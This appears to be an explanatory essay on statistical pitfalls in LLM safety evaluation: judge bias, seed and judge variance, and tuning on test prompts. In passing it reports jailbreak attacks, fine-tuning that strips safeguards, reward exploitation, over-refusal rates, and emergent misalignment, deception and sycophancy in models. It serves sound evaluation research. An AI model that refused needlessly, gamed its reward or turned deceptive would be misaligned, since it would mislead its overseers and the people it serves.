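Pairing matters more, because the z-tests treat the two sets of answers as unrelated samples although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.002 if Claude had also failed on all 18 prompts that o1 failed, and about 0.18 if it had failed on none of them. The difference would be significant if the models shared at least 13 failures, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published totals whether they did. On StrongREJECT, the automated judge's counts would give a significant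 difference however the failures overlapped.

It is also doubtful whether the StrongREJECT scores are counts. OpenAI labelled them "Goodness@0.1". A later OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), explains that this measure comes from trying every jailbreak on each harmful prompt, averaging the scores of the worst 10% of responses, and then averaging over prompts. Such averages vary no more than pass-or-fail results with the same mean, and usually less, so the z-test probably overstates the noise. However, the later paper used only 60 StrongREJECT prompts, after removing those that did not violate OpenAI's policies. If the 2024 comparison used the same 60, the z-test would give a p-value of about 0.21 instead of 0.004.

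Beyer and colleagues also set a demanding standard, because they require a significant gain on both benchmarks. In economics, a Pareto improvement only has to make something better and nothing worse. The XSTest interval runs from about 1 point worse to 9 points better, so if the automated judge is reliable, the public data come close to showing that o1 resisted attacks better without refusing more harmless requests. But OpenAI claimed that o1 was better on both measures, which the data don't show.

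Beyer and colleagues write that the paper's findings as a whole "remain sound and well-supported", but only because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Other researchers can't use those datasets to repeat the comparison.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

More prompts would not have corrected the judge's harsher treatment of Claude. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on which harmful requests the researchers care about, what they count as success and what the attacker may do. They argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it has what they call conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

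Conceptual coherence means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If a medical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, no number of patients would make the comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the higher-scoring method and judged the most promising one, but had judged only a single answer from the other method. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

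A safety training paper could make the same mistake by testing its own model with one attempt per request and taking the baseline's score from a paper that allowed many. The new model would look much safer even if the training had done nothing.

Measurement validity means that the test measures those probabilities accurately. A test can fall short by using "harmful" prompts that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answered all ten would have had a high attack success rate without doing much wrong.

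A judge that makes different errors on different models also undermines validity. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected score is:

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For one model, the judge correctly marks 90% of harmful answers as harmful (the true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly marks 30% of harmless answers as harmful (the false positive rate, or FPR), so the model's measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the other, the TPR is 76% and the FPR is 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. A larger test would make this 14-point gap look more certain, even though the models are equally safe. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and correcting the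 measured rates where the judge's errors differ substantially.

They exempt red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) when its purpose is to find examples of failure. One harmful answer proves that a model can give one, so no sample-size calculation is needed.

### The case for small tests

Small tests can also support comparisons when the effect is large. If training cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 30%, about 40 prompts per model give 80% power, even without pairing. Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets but accept this point, citing a 2025 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed nearly every time. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 94% on its true success rate, and few readers would need a more precise figure.

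Limited computing power is another reason to accept 50 prompts. One widely used automated attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt. Testing one model takes 12.8 million passes on 50 prompts and 102 million on all 400 HarmBench prompts. A researcher with a fixed compute budget may have to choose between a strong attack on a few prompts and a weak attack on many. The strong attack is often the better choice, because resistance to weak attacks, however precisely measured, is little evidence of safety. Experiments that need less compute also let small university groups try more ideas.

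However, Beyer and colleagues point out that when every team picks its own subset of prompts, later researchers have to rerun all the baselines, and sometimes retrain the models, to make a fair comparison. The need to save compute also doesn't justify using a subset in tests of over-refusal, which usually need just one answer per prompt.

Polo and colleagues (2024), cited by Beyer and colleagues, found that 100 carefully selected questions could reliably approximate scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000. This is a strong argument for designing small tests well, but it doesn't justify using 50 prompts without explaining where they came from. Safety training may also change a model's behaviour in ways not seen in earlier models, so researchers would need to check that scores on a small subset of questions still match those on the full benchmark for newly trained models.

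Machine learning has progressed for years with imperfect measurements. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found that improvements in model design developed on one image dataset often carried over to different data. Image generators improved rapidly even though critics showed that the usual metrics disagreed with human perception. These are good reasons to think that a field can find better methods through many noisy experiments, but weaker reasons to believe any one experiment, since a field can advance while many of its individual claims are wrong. People can also see that image generators have improved by looking at the pictures, whereas a rare safety failure may go unnoticed until it does harm.

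The defence applies to several of the results above. In the 2025 paper on rational and moral preferences, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's StrongREJECT score from 0.22 to 0.84. Even if the test had only 50 prompts, that gain would be about eight standard errors. Sampling noise is equally unlikely to explain OpenAI's claim that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, since o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.22, although the two models differ in more than their safety training.

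The same 2025 paper describes its fine-tuned model as better than Claude 3.5, which scored 0.79, and competitive with o1. These comparisons are much less certain. If the scores are treated as pass rates, a test would need about 940 prompts per model to detect a 5-point lead over Claude with 80% power, and about 1,180 to detect the 4-point deficit against o1. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results on each one might cut those numbers in half. Small tests also can't support the claim that o1 leads Claude by 4 points on XSTest, or a claim to have halved a 1% failure rate.

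Claims that safety training has no side effects need large tests too, because a weak test will usually find no difference even when there is one. Suppose the baseline refuses 5% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. By Wang's rule of thumb, the test has 80% power only for an increase of about 4 percentage points or more. If the new model refused 7.5% of the prompts, the test would probably show no significant change.

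## How much does the result change if the model is retrained, resampled or judged again?

A confidence interval computed over prompts describes only the models the researchers tested. But safety training papers usually make a claim about a method, and anyone who adopts the method will train a new, somewhat different model.

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to release a particular model only needs to know how that model behaves, but a researcher recommending a training method also needs to know how other runs might turn out.

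### Four sources of variation

Suppose researchers train two methods R times each and test every model on the same n prompts, with K answers per prompt. They then have m judges score all the answers. The variance of the difference between the two methods' average scores is roughly:

variance = 2T/R + P/n + 2A/(R × n × K) + J/m

- T is the variance between training runs of the same method.
- P is the variance between prompts (ω² in the paired-test formula above).
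- A is the variance between repeated answers (σ² in the same formula).
- J is the variance between judges in the gap they find between the two methods. A judge that is equally harsh on both adds nothing to J.

The standard error is the square root of the total variance. The formula is a simplification because a second training run may do better on some prompts and worse on others. Wang calls the variance from prompts "data noise" and the variance from answers "prediction noise".

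| What researchers add | Variation it reduces | Variation it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Training, answers | Prompts, judge |
| Prompts | Prompts, answers | Training, judge |
| Answers per prompt | Answers | Training, prompts, judge |
| Judges | Judge | Training, prompts, answers |

If training runs differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance between runs, T, is 9. With one run for each of the two methods, the training term is 2 × 9 = 18, which alone gives a standard error of 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference therefore extends at least 8.3 points either way, even with a million prompts and a perfect judge.

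The next table shows how this minimum shrinks with more runs. The middle column applies when the researchers already know the standard deviation. The last column applies in the more common case, where they estimate it from the same few runs and so need a multiplier larger than 1.96.

| Runs per method | Half-width, known standard deviation | Typical half-width, estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
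| 1 | 8.3 points | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 5.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 3 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |

Training variation matters most when the test set is large. In the running example, suppose the baseline is a finished model that won't be retrained, and that results from new runs of the winning configuration have a standard deviation of 3 points. Including this variation increases the half-width of the simple interval from 13.5 to 14.7 points with 50 prompts, and from 3.0 to 6.6 points with 1,000. If a team trains only once, adding more prompts soon does little to reduce the total uncertainty.

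When a paper reports only one run, readers can calculate how much variation between training runs would make the result's interval include zero. Latif and colleagues found a 3.8-point gap between training with and without the anchor, and the interval for that gap would include zero if the standard deviation between runs exceeded about 1.1 points. The interval for their main result, a 5.5-point drop from the original model, would exclude zero up to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, partly because the original model is fixed and only one side of the comparison varies.

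### Training the model again

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary between training runs. They studied fine-tuning on everyday instructions, which tends to weaken a model's refusals, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety training. They fine-tuned two small open models on two instruction datasets, with five random seeds per pairing, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They tested every checkpoint on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

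In the most variable of 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of epochs, the model fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. A range of 9 points across five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, but the typical spread was smaller.

Some of those 9 points may also come from randomness in the answers rather than from training. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word). If every prompt had the same 77% chance of a harmful answer, this randomness alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, and five scores would typically span nearly 5 points. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the actual effect is smaller.

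The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed. The Llama models were also more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but this effect was smaller, and Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with only one training run might have concluded otherwise.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner measurement in *Phantom Gains*, although they studied mathematics, not safety. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own solutions to problems. One method kept the solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts, and another, called STaR, kept those with the correct answer. For comparison, a third method trained the model on solutions from a larger "teacher" model. The table shows how accuracy changed in each run, with standard deviations calculated from the three runs.

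| Method and test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, borderline problems | +4.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| STaR, borderline problems | +5.6 | +5.6 | +6.9 | 0.8 |
| Majority vote, competition problems | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 | 2.4 |
| Larger teacher, competition problems | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 | 1.4 |

Each model answered every problem 128 times, so random variation in the answers contributes less than a point to these changes. A paper with only the first run on the borderline problems would have reported an improvement, but the later two runs reversed it. Although the first run used a larger set of problems, the reversal also appears on the 175 problems common to all three runs. On those, majority voting gained 20 problems and lost 11 in the first run, gained 19 and lost 29 in the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third.

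That paper could also have reported a reassuringly narrow interval for the ratio of lost to gained problems. Resampling the problems from the first run gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.79, but the ratios from the three seeds range from 0.55 to 1.53, which is about three times as wide.

Running several seeds doesn't help if the analysis ignores them. Xu and colleagues show that pooling the problems from two runs of each method would give a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between STaR and majority voting. They don't rely on it, because pooling treats problems from the same run as independent evidence about the method. A permutation test avoids this by treating each run as a single observation and measuring how often randomly relabelling the runs would separate the methods at least as clearly. All three STaR runs improved accuracy by more than any majority-vote run. But there are only 20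 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them are this extreme, so the p-value is 0.10. That is the lowest value this test can give with three runs per method, and a fourth run of each would lower the minimum to 0.029.

Chance can matter even more when a paper claims that a safeguard will survive later training by a user. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two published safeguards designed to do this in models whose weights anyone can download. They tested the released models under almost the same conditions as the original papers and found that changing the random seed could be enough to make both safeguards fail.

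The original test code for one of the safeguards fixed every random choice, so repeating that test would have reproduced the published figure without revealing that other runs could end differently. The seeds here affected a user's later training, and nobody retrained the safeguard itself, so the results don't show how much a safeguard varies from one training run to the next.

An average over seeds would also be the wrong summary for this kind of claim, since an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in five removed a safeguard, someone who made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to clearly defined threats, and compare this to how safes are certified. One rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

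Retraining with a different random seed sometimes changes the result very little. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop a model from exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it. Li, Song and colleagues used the method to train models with three seeds and compared each model's answers with GPT-4.1's on the same 300 prompts. All three runs had a win rate of 24.0% after 100 training steps and 45.0% after 300.

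This agreement is surprisingly close. If each comparison were independent, with a 45% chance of a win, the highest and lowest of three scores would typically differ by about 5 points. Using the same prompts each time narrows the spread, but exact ties at two checkpoints are still unusual, and the paper's separate main run reached 47%. The conclusion doesn't depend on such close agreement, because CARE's final lead over a version with one of its two main components removed was 23 points, far more than the 8-point minimum calculated above. But the researchers reseeded only CARE, so it is unknown how much the rival methods' scores vary.

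### Asking the same model again

A model's score can also change without further training. Fraser and colleagues ran the same 440 prompts through the same models five times and found that the scores usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They warn that a "lucky" or "unlucky" evaluation could affect a researcher's interpretation.

Xu and colleagues nearly reported a safety problem for this reason. Besides the mathematics tests, they checked whether self-training had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A first check with 10 prompts showed a 10-point fall in refusals after STaR training. They then wrote 50 prompts, collected four answers to each, and ran the whole test three times on the same saved models. For majority voting, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant, with an interval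 from −19.6 to −3.4, so anyone who had run only that test could have published it as evidence that self-training reduces safety.

The 200 answers also gave less information than 200 independent answers would, because the four answers to each prompt tend to be alike. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points, and grouping them by prompt raises it to between 4.4 and 5.7 points. The test could therefore reliably detect only changes of about 9 to 12 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that any real change was probably smaller than about 11 points, and that a better test would need more prompts, not more answers to each prompt.

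Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick its most likely next word. Many researchers do this to remove noise from the answers, but it doesn't make the results fully repeatable. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, and on 7.5% of them one answer was right and the other wrong. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together and the grouping slightly affects the computation. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers sent 64 requests at once, compared with 4 when they sent them one at a time.

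The problem is worst for questions that a model gets right about half the time. On 1,163 such questions, 18.9% of the temperature-zero verdicts changed between two tests of an identical model. When the researchers instead sampled 128 answers per question and ignored small changes around the halfway mark, under 1% of verdicts changed. Latif and colleagues also got conflicting results from two temperature-zero runs, with a rival method appearing to help in one and harm in the other.

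Researchers can measure this noise directly by testing an unchanged model more than once. Xu and colleagues already had such repeats, because each of their experiments began by testing the same untrained model. They used them to check a popular measure of how many previously unsolved problems a model has learned to solve, counting a problem as learned if the model answered it correctly at least twice in 128 attempts. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, none of 25 unsolved problems counted as newly learned, but the average over all 110 possible comparisons was 5.8% of unsolved problems. A noise check can therefore mislead if researchers run it only once.

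### The same prompts or new ones?

Asking the same prompts again can establish a model's benchmark score very precisely without showing how the model would do on other prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes these two quantities in its 2026 report AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its average over the wider population of questions that the set represents. NIST's statistical model separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

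Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to 100 of 200 test prompts and never to the other 100. Its harmful-answer rate on this benchmark is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. But that figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way as an estimate for similar prompts in general, because another 200 prompts might include more or fewer that the model fails on.

The narrower interval is right for a developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a standard list of requests, but researchers claiming that a method makes models safer should use the wider one. Even the wider interval is valid only if the test prompts resemble a random sample of the requests that matter, and benchmark designers seldom choose prompts that way.

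Published error bars often measure only how much a result varies across repeated attempts at the same tasks, without making this clear. OpenAI calculates the error bars in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and Messing quotes the company's caution that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at those tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, the intervals don't overlap. When Messing recalculated them to allow for different tasks and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

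### Judging the answers again

In some tests, the choice of judge causes more variation than anything else. Messing took 141 answers from four models to prompts in the AILuminate safety benchmark and had three model judges score them repeatedly, using five versions of the judging instructions. About 73% of the variance in the average score came from the judges:

- 43.8% came from some judges being stricter than others overall.
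- 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.
- 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions.

Differences between answers within each hazard category accounted for another 20.8%. Most answers were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the few borderline ones.

Across this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for all these sources, so the corrected intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions of the instructions and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the single-judge test and reduce the error by only another 5%.

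A larger test can make an interval from a single judge more misleading. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five versions of the instructions. The ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one version contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because it had narrowed around that one judge's result.

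These figures don't apply directly to a comparison of two training methods. Messing analysed an average score over four models, which a strict judge lowers. A judge biases a comparison when it is harsher on one model than on the other, as the StrongREJECT judge was on Claude. Messing notes that the analysis doesn't measure this difference. A safety training paper therefore needs to show how the gap between its models changes from judge to judge.

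Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same text, as Beyer and colleagues found when they compared two judges on 5.3 million answers. High agreement between judges can also be misleading when most verdicts are ties. *SHARD* checked its main judge, Gemma 4, against two others, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5. They agreed with Gemma on which answer was less harmful in 94% to 99% of cases, but Gemma had called nearly all of these comparisons ties. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least 96% were ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with Gemma about as often as the other two judges did (95% and 97%).

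The helpfulness results are more informative because ties were less common. Agreement ranged from 74% to 92%, and the judges differed mainly in how readily they declared a tie rather than in which answer they preferred. Gemma agreed with the majority of human raters on about 76% of the helpfulness comparisons and 82% of the harmlessness comparisons, in a sample of 50.

Averaging the scores of more judges reduces the errors that differ between judges, but not the errors they share. If every judge mistakes a polite tone for safety, the average will favour the politer model. Only a comparison with something other than these judges, such as careful human labels, can reveal a shared error.

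### Can one training run be enough?

The main argument for training a model only once is that retraining takes a lot of compute, which is why *SHARD* resampled answers instead. Training its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took 19.4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), while producing and judging the test answers took about one.

The full experiment also covered seven models and several training methods, so running all of it five times would have taken five times as much compute. But repeating part of it seems feasible. Training the largest model took under five hours on four processors, so four more runs would have taken less than a day, and the smaller models needed less time.

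A single training run is also easier to justify when the effect is large. After SHARD's training, the judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's new answers to its original ones in 89.7% of comparisons and the original ones in 9.1%. A difference of a few points between training runs couldn't plausibly reverse that result. It could more easily change the ranking of two methods with close scores, and published claims that one method is better than another most often involve close scores.

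A compromise is to retrain one small model several times and use the variation in its results as a guide to how much the others would vary. This is better than no estimate, but one training method's variation may not predict another's. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, STaR and majority voting used the same starting model and differed mainly in which solutions they kept, yet one method's results varied by less than a point between runs and the other's by 3.5 points.

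## What happens when settings are chosen on the prompts that give the headline score?

The team in the running example trained 12 models, scored them all on the same 50 prompts and reported the best. The arithmetic so far applies only to a team that trained one model. Suppose that none of the 12 configurations has any effect, so each model would win half its comparisons in the long run, and suppose for now that the 12 scores are independent.

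### The best of twelve

A single useless model has a 5.9% chance of winning at least 31 of 50 comparisons, so the chance that all 12 fall short is 0.941^12, or 48%. The team therefore has a 52% chance of seeing at least one score of 62% or higher from a method that does nothing. It also has an 18% chance of seeing at least one model win 33 or more, which would look statistically significant to a reader who didn't know about the other 11.

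The same reasoning gives the expected top score. The best model has at least k wins unless all 12 have fewer than k, so the probability that it has at least k is 1 − F^12, where F is one model's chance of winning fewer than k. Summing this over k from 1 to 50 gives the best model's expected number of wins, which is 30.7, or 61.5%. The team's 62% is therefore almost exactly what the best of 12 useless models would score on average.

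A shortcut works for any number of configurations K and prompts n:

expected excess = κ × 0.5/√n

The first factor, κ, is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrites that score best. They give κ as 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 12 draws, κ is 1.63. The second factor is the standard error of one win rate when the true rate is 50%, which is 7.07 points for 50 prompts. The excess for 12 draws is therefore 1.63 × 7.07 = 11.5 points.

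A common approximation replaces κ with √(2 ln K). The chance that a normal draw lands more than z standard errors above the average falls roughly like e^(−z²/2), and the best of K draws tends to land where that chance is about 1 in K. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/K gives z = √(2 ln K). Under this formula, going from 12 configurations to 144 multiplies the excess by only 1.4. But the approximation is too high for small searches, as Hu and Tang point out. For 12 configurations it gives 2.23 instead of 1.63, which would put the expected best score at 65.8%.

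The next table gives the expected excess, in percentage points, when every configuration truly wins half its comparisons and the scores are independent.

| Configurations tried | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 108 | 17.9 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the excess. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for designing benchmarks. To keep the expected excess below ε, a test needs about (δ/ε)² prompts, where δ is the excess multiplied by √n. In the running example, δ is 1.63 × 0.5, or about 0.81. Keeping the excess below 2 points would take about 1,700 prompts, and keeping it below 1 point about 6,600.

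If the configurations differ in true win rate, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. In Hu and Tang's model, the true variance (25) and the noise variance (50) add up to 75, so the highest-scoring of 12 configurations leads the average by 1.63 × √75, or 14.1 points. True differences make up a third of the variance, so a third of that lead (4.7 points) is real and the other 9.4 points are luck. Choosing by test score therefore tends to find a better configuration, but the team is wrong to report the same score as an estimate of how good that configuration is.

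### Shared prompts and a shared baseline

The 12 scores are correlated because every model answers the same 50 prompts and is compared with the same baseline answers. If the baseline answered one prompt badly, most of the 12 models will beat it on that prompt. This kind of luck raises all the scores together, so it can't help one configuration rank above the others.

If ρ is the correlation between two configurations' scores, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 11.5 to 8.1 points, and the chance that at least one useless model reaches 31 wins falls from 52% to about 31%.

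Hu and Tang measured how much noise their candidates shared. In each round, they compared four rewrites of an instruction with the current version on the same questions. Between 44% and 60% of the noise variance was specific to individual rewrites. With that much unshared noise, the excess in the running example would be between 7.6 and 8.9 points. This range is only a rough guide, because models trained with different learning rates may be more or less alike than rewrites of one instruction. The team in the example could calculate the correlation from its own prompt-by-prompt results.

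The shared luck still affects the reported score. Fifty prompts on which the baseline happens to be weak would make all 12 models look better than they are. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for that error, but not for the extra 8 points or so that come from choosing the highest-scoring model.

### Other ways to choose on the score

Hyperparameters are only one of the things a team can choose by looking at its results. If the team in the example had trained each configuration with three seeds and saved four checkpoints from each run, it would have had 144 scores to pick from. (Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the excess would be smaller than for 144 independent scores.)

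Fixing the stopping point in advance removes one of these choices. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, trains for 300 steps in its main comparison, reports the scores at step 300, and labels its longer runs separately. A team that reports whichever checkpoint has the lowest unsafe rate on the test prompts is tuning on the test set, even if it never changed a hyperparameter.

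Picking the best seed has a similar effect. If training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five is on average 3.5 points better than a typical run, so someone who repeats the method should expect a result that much worse.

Searches can become especially large in steering, which changes a model's behaviour without training by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it answers. The researcher has to choose a layer and a strength for the vector, and testing another combination only requires generating new answers. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) searches 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32. It searches on a validation split, which is good practice, but its plots show the highest validation accuracy across layers for each strength. Each point is the best of 18 scores, so the plotted accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

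Teams also choose the settings of the test itself. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could appear to make a model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with six versions of the test code, all of which a careful researcher might have used. The attack success rate was between 71% and 85% in the five versions with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and 47% in the one without. A team could get a better headline number by trying several versions of the test code, wordings of the judge's instructions or subsets of a benchmark, and reporting only the best result.

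Testing one change at a time doesn't avoid the problem if the team keeps only the changes that seem to help. Hu and Tang work out the case of a harmful change whose true effect is one standard error below zero, which in the running example means a true win rate of 43%. The changed model would appear to beat the baseline about 16% of the time. When it did, its score would be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, and the team would report a win rate of about 54%.

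### How published papers chose their settings

Most of the evidence in Li and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on their search over 108 configurations, although the search looks like a clear case of tuning on the test set. They combined six learning rates, three numbers of epochs and six batch sizes (the number of examples in each training step), and trained every configuration on the same 1,200 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Besides the SALAD-Bench and S-Eval scores, they measured over-refusal on XSTest for 60 of the configurations. The one they adopted had the highest combined score on SALAD-Bench and XSTest among those 60.

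For their headline result, Li and colleagues compare their own dataset of 2,400 examples with two larger ones, TRIDENT and WildJailbreak, on nine benchmarks, including all three from the grid search. But the models in that comparison used a learning rate ten times as high as the grid's winning settings. Li and colleagues tuned the settings for these models on separate validation sets of 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, so the paper doesn't show tuning on the test set for its headline result. The grid's winning settings affected that result only indirectly, because Li and colleagues used them while choosing the mix of examples on the validation prompts.

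The smaller comparison of five ways to pick training examples did use the grid's settings, but even there, luck in the search can explain very little. SALAD-Bench has 5,000 prompts that combine a harmful request with an attack. At an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the luckiest of 108 independent configurations would score about 1.1 points too low. The paper's selection method had an unsafe rate of 10.0% on those prompts, compared with 19.7% for random selection. The published grid also didn't include any of the five datasets, so its scores couldn't have shown which settings favoured which method.

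In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose training settings without looking at misalignment scores, so they could not favour settings that happened to produce high or low ones. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets to test whether one can predict before training that a dataset will make a model deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. For most of the models with public weights, they tried several configurations on one dataset, kept the one with the lowest loss (prediction error) on 1,000 held-out examples of general instruction data, and used it for every dataset. For OpenAI's models, they fixed the number of epochs and let the company's software choose the other settings.

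They also found a leak in their own data splits and measured its effect. They had used six harmless datasets to set the thresholds for how large a change counts as misalignment, and one of the six was also in the test set. Recalculating the thresholds without it changed 8 of the 426 test labels and raised the forecaster's AUROC from 0.797 to 0.799. AUROC measures ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

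A researcher developing a safety method may not be able to copy this approach, because the settings that best preserve general ability may be ones that barely change the model. For example, *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026), which is about languages and not safety, adds a second term to the training objective and uses the ordinary language-modelling loss to choose the term's weight. The baseline usually has the lower loss, because it is trained on that loss alone. In the running example, the same rule might pick the weakest safety term.

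Most researchers therefore choose settings by the behaviour they want, but on prompts outside the test set. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tries to make models follow the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them. It chose its steering strengths on 30 synthetic examples that are in neither of its two test benchmarks. Thirty examples can't reliably separate similar strengths, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. But a poor choice would only lower the reported score. *Learning to Steer* (2025) used 200 training examples to choose the layer for its safety experiments. *SteeringSafety* (2025) searched a grid of layers and strengths on a validation split, and also rejected settings that changed the model too much on ordinary prompts.

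Some papers leave it unclear whether settings were chosen on the test prompts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared ways to stop narrow fine-tuning, such as training on insecure code, from making a model misaligned in general. They measured general misalignment mainly with 24 questions (eight in three formats each). They chose each method's settings to balance low misalignment with other goals. The main text doesn't mention separate questions for this tuning, though that doesn't prove they tuned on the 24 test questions.

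Even if the settings were chosen on the prompts that give the headline score, the main finding would stand. On one dataset, fine-tuning without any defence led to misaligned answers 25.3% of the time, and the best data-mixing method reduced this to 0.8%. The average reductions for the two best methods were 94.3% and 96.6%. Luck in choosing the settings couldn't produce reductions that large, but it could easily affect which of the two methods came first, especially as each score came from a single training run.

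### More tuning for the new method than for the baseline

Suppose an old and a new method both have a true unsafe rate of 15%, and researchers test them on 200 prompts with one answer per prompt. The standard error of each score is 2.5 points. If the researchers try 12 configurations of the new method and one of the old, and the scores are independent, the best new score will average about 11%, a 4-point improvement from luck alone. The old method may also be at a real disadvantage because its only tested configuration may not suit it.

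Comparing methods at the same setting doesn't necessarily solve this. *Selective Steering* (2026) found the setting that scored best with its own way of choosing layers, then tested four other ways at that setting. It presents this as a fair comparison, but any of the four might have scored better at a setting chosen for it.

The headline comparison by Li and colleagues may also favor their new dataset because of how they chose the settings. They used the same settings for every dataset so that only the data would differ, but they had tuned those settings for 2,400 examples, and the full WildJailbreak dataset has 262,000. WildJailbreak's original recipe used twice the learning rate and mixed in general instruction data. On a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, their Llama model scored 82.3 when trained on the new dataset and 79.4 when trained on the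 full WildJailbreak. Tuning the settings for WildJailbreak might close that gap. The new dataset's lead over random samples of 2,400 examples from the rival datasets was at least 9.8 points on both models they tested, so tuning is much less likely to close it.

The cross-lingual paper favors the baseline, because it chooses the learning rate on baseline runs and then uses the same rate for the new method. If the new method still scores higher, unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation.

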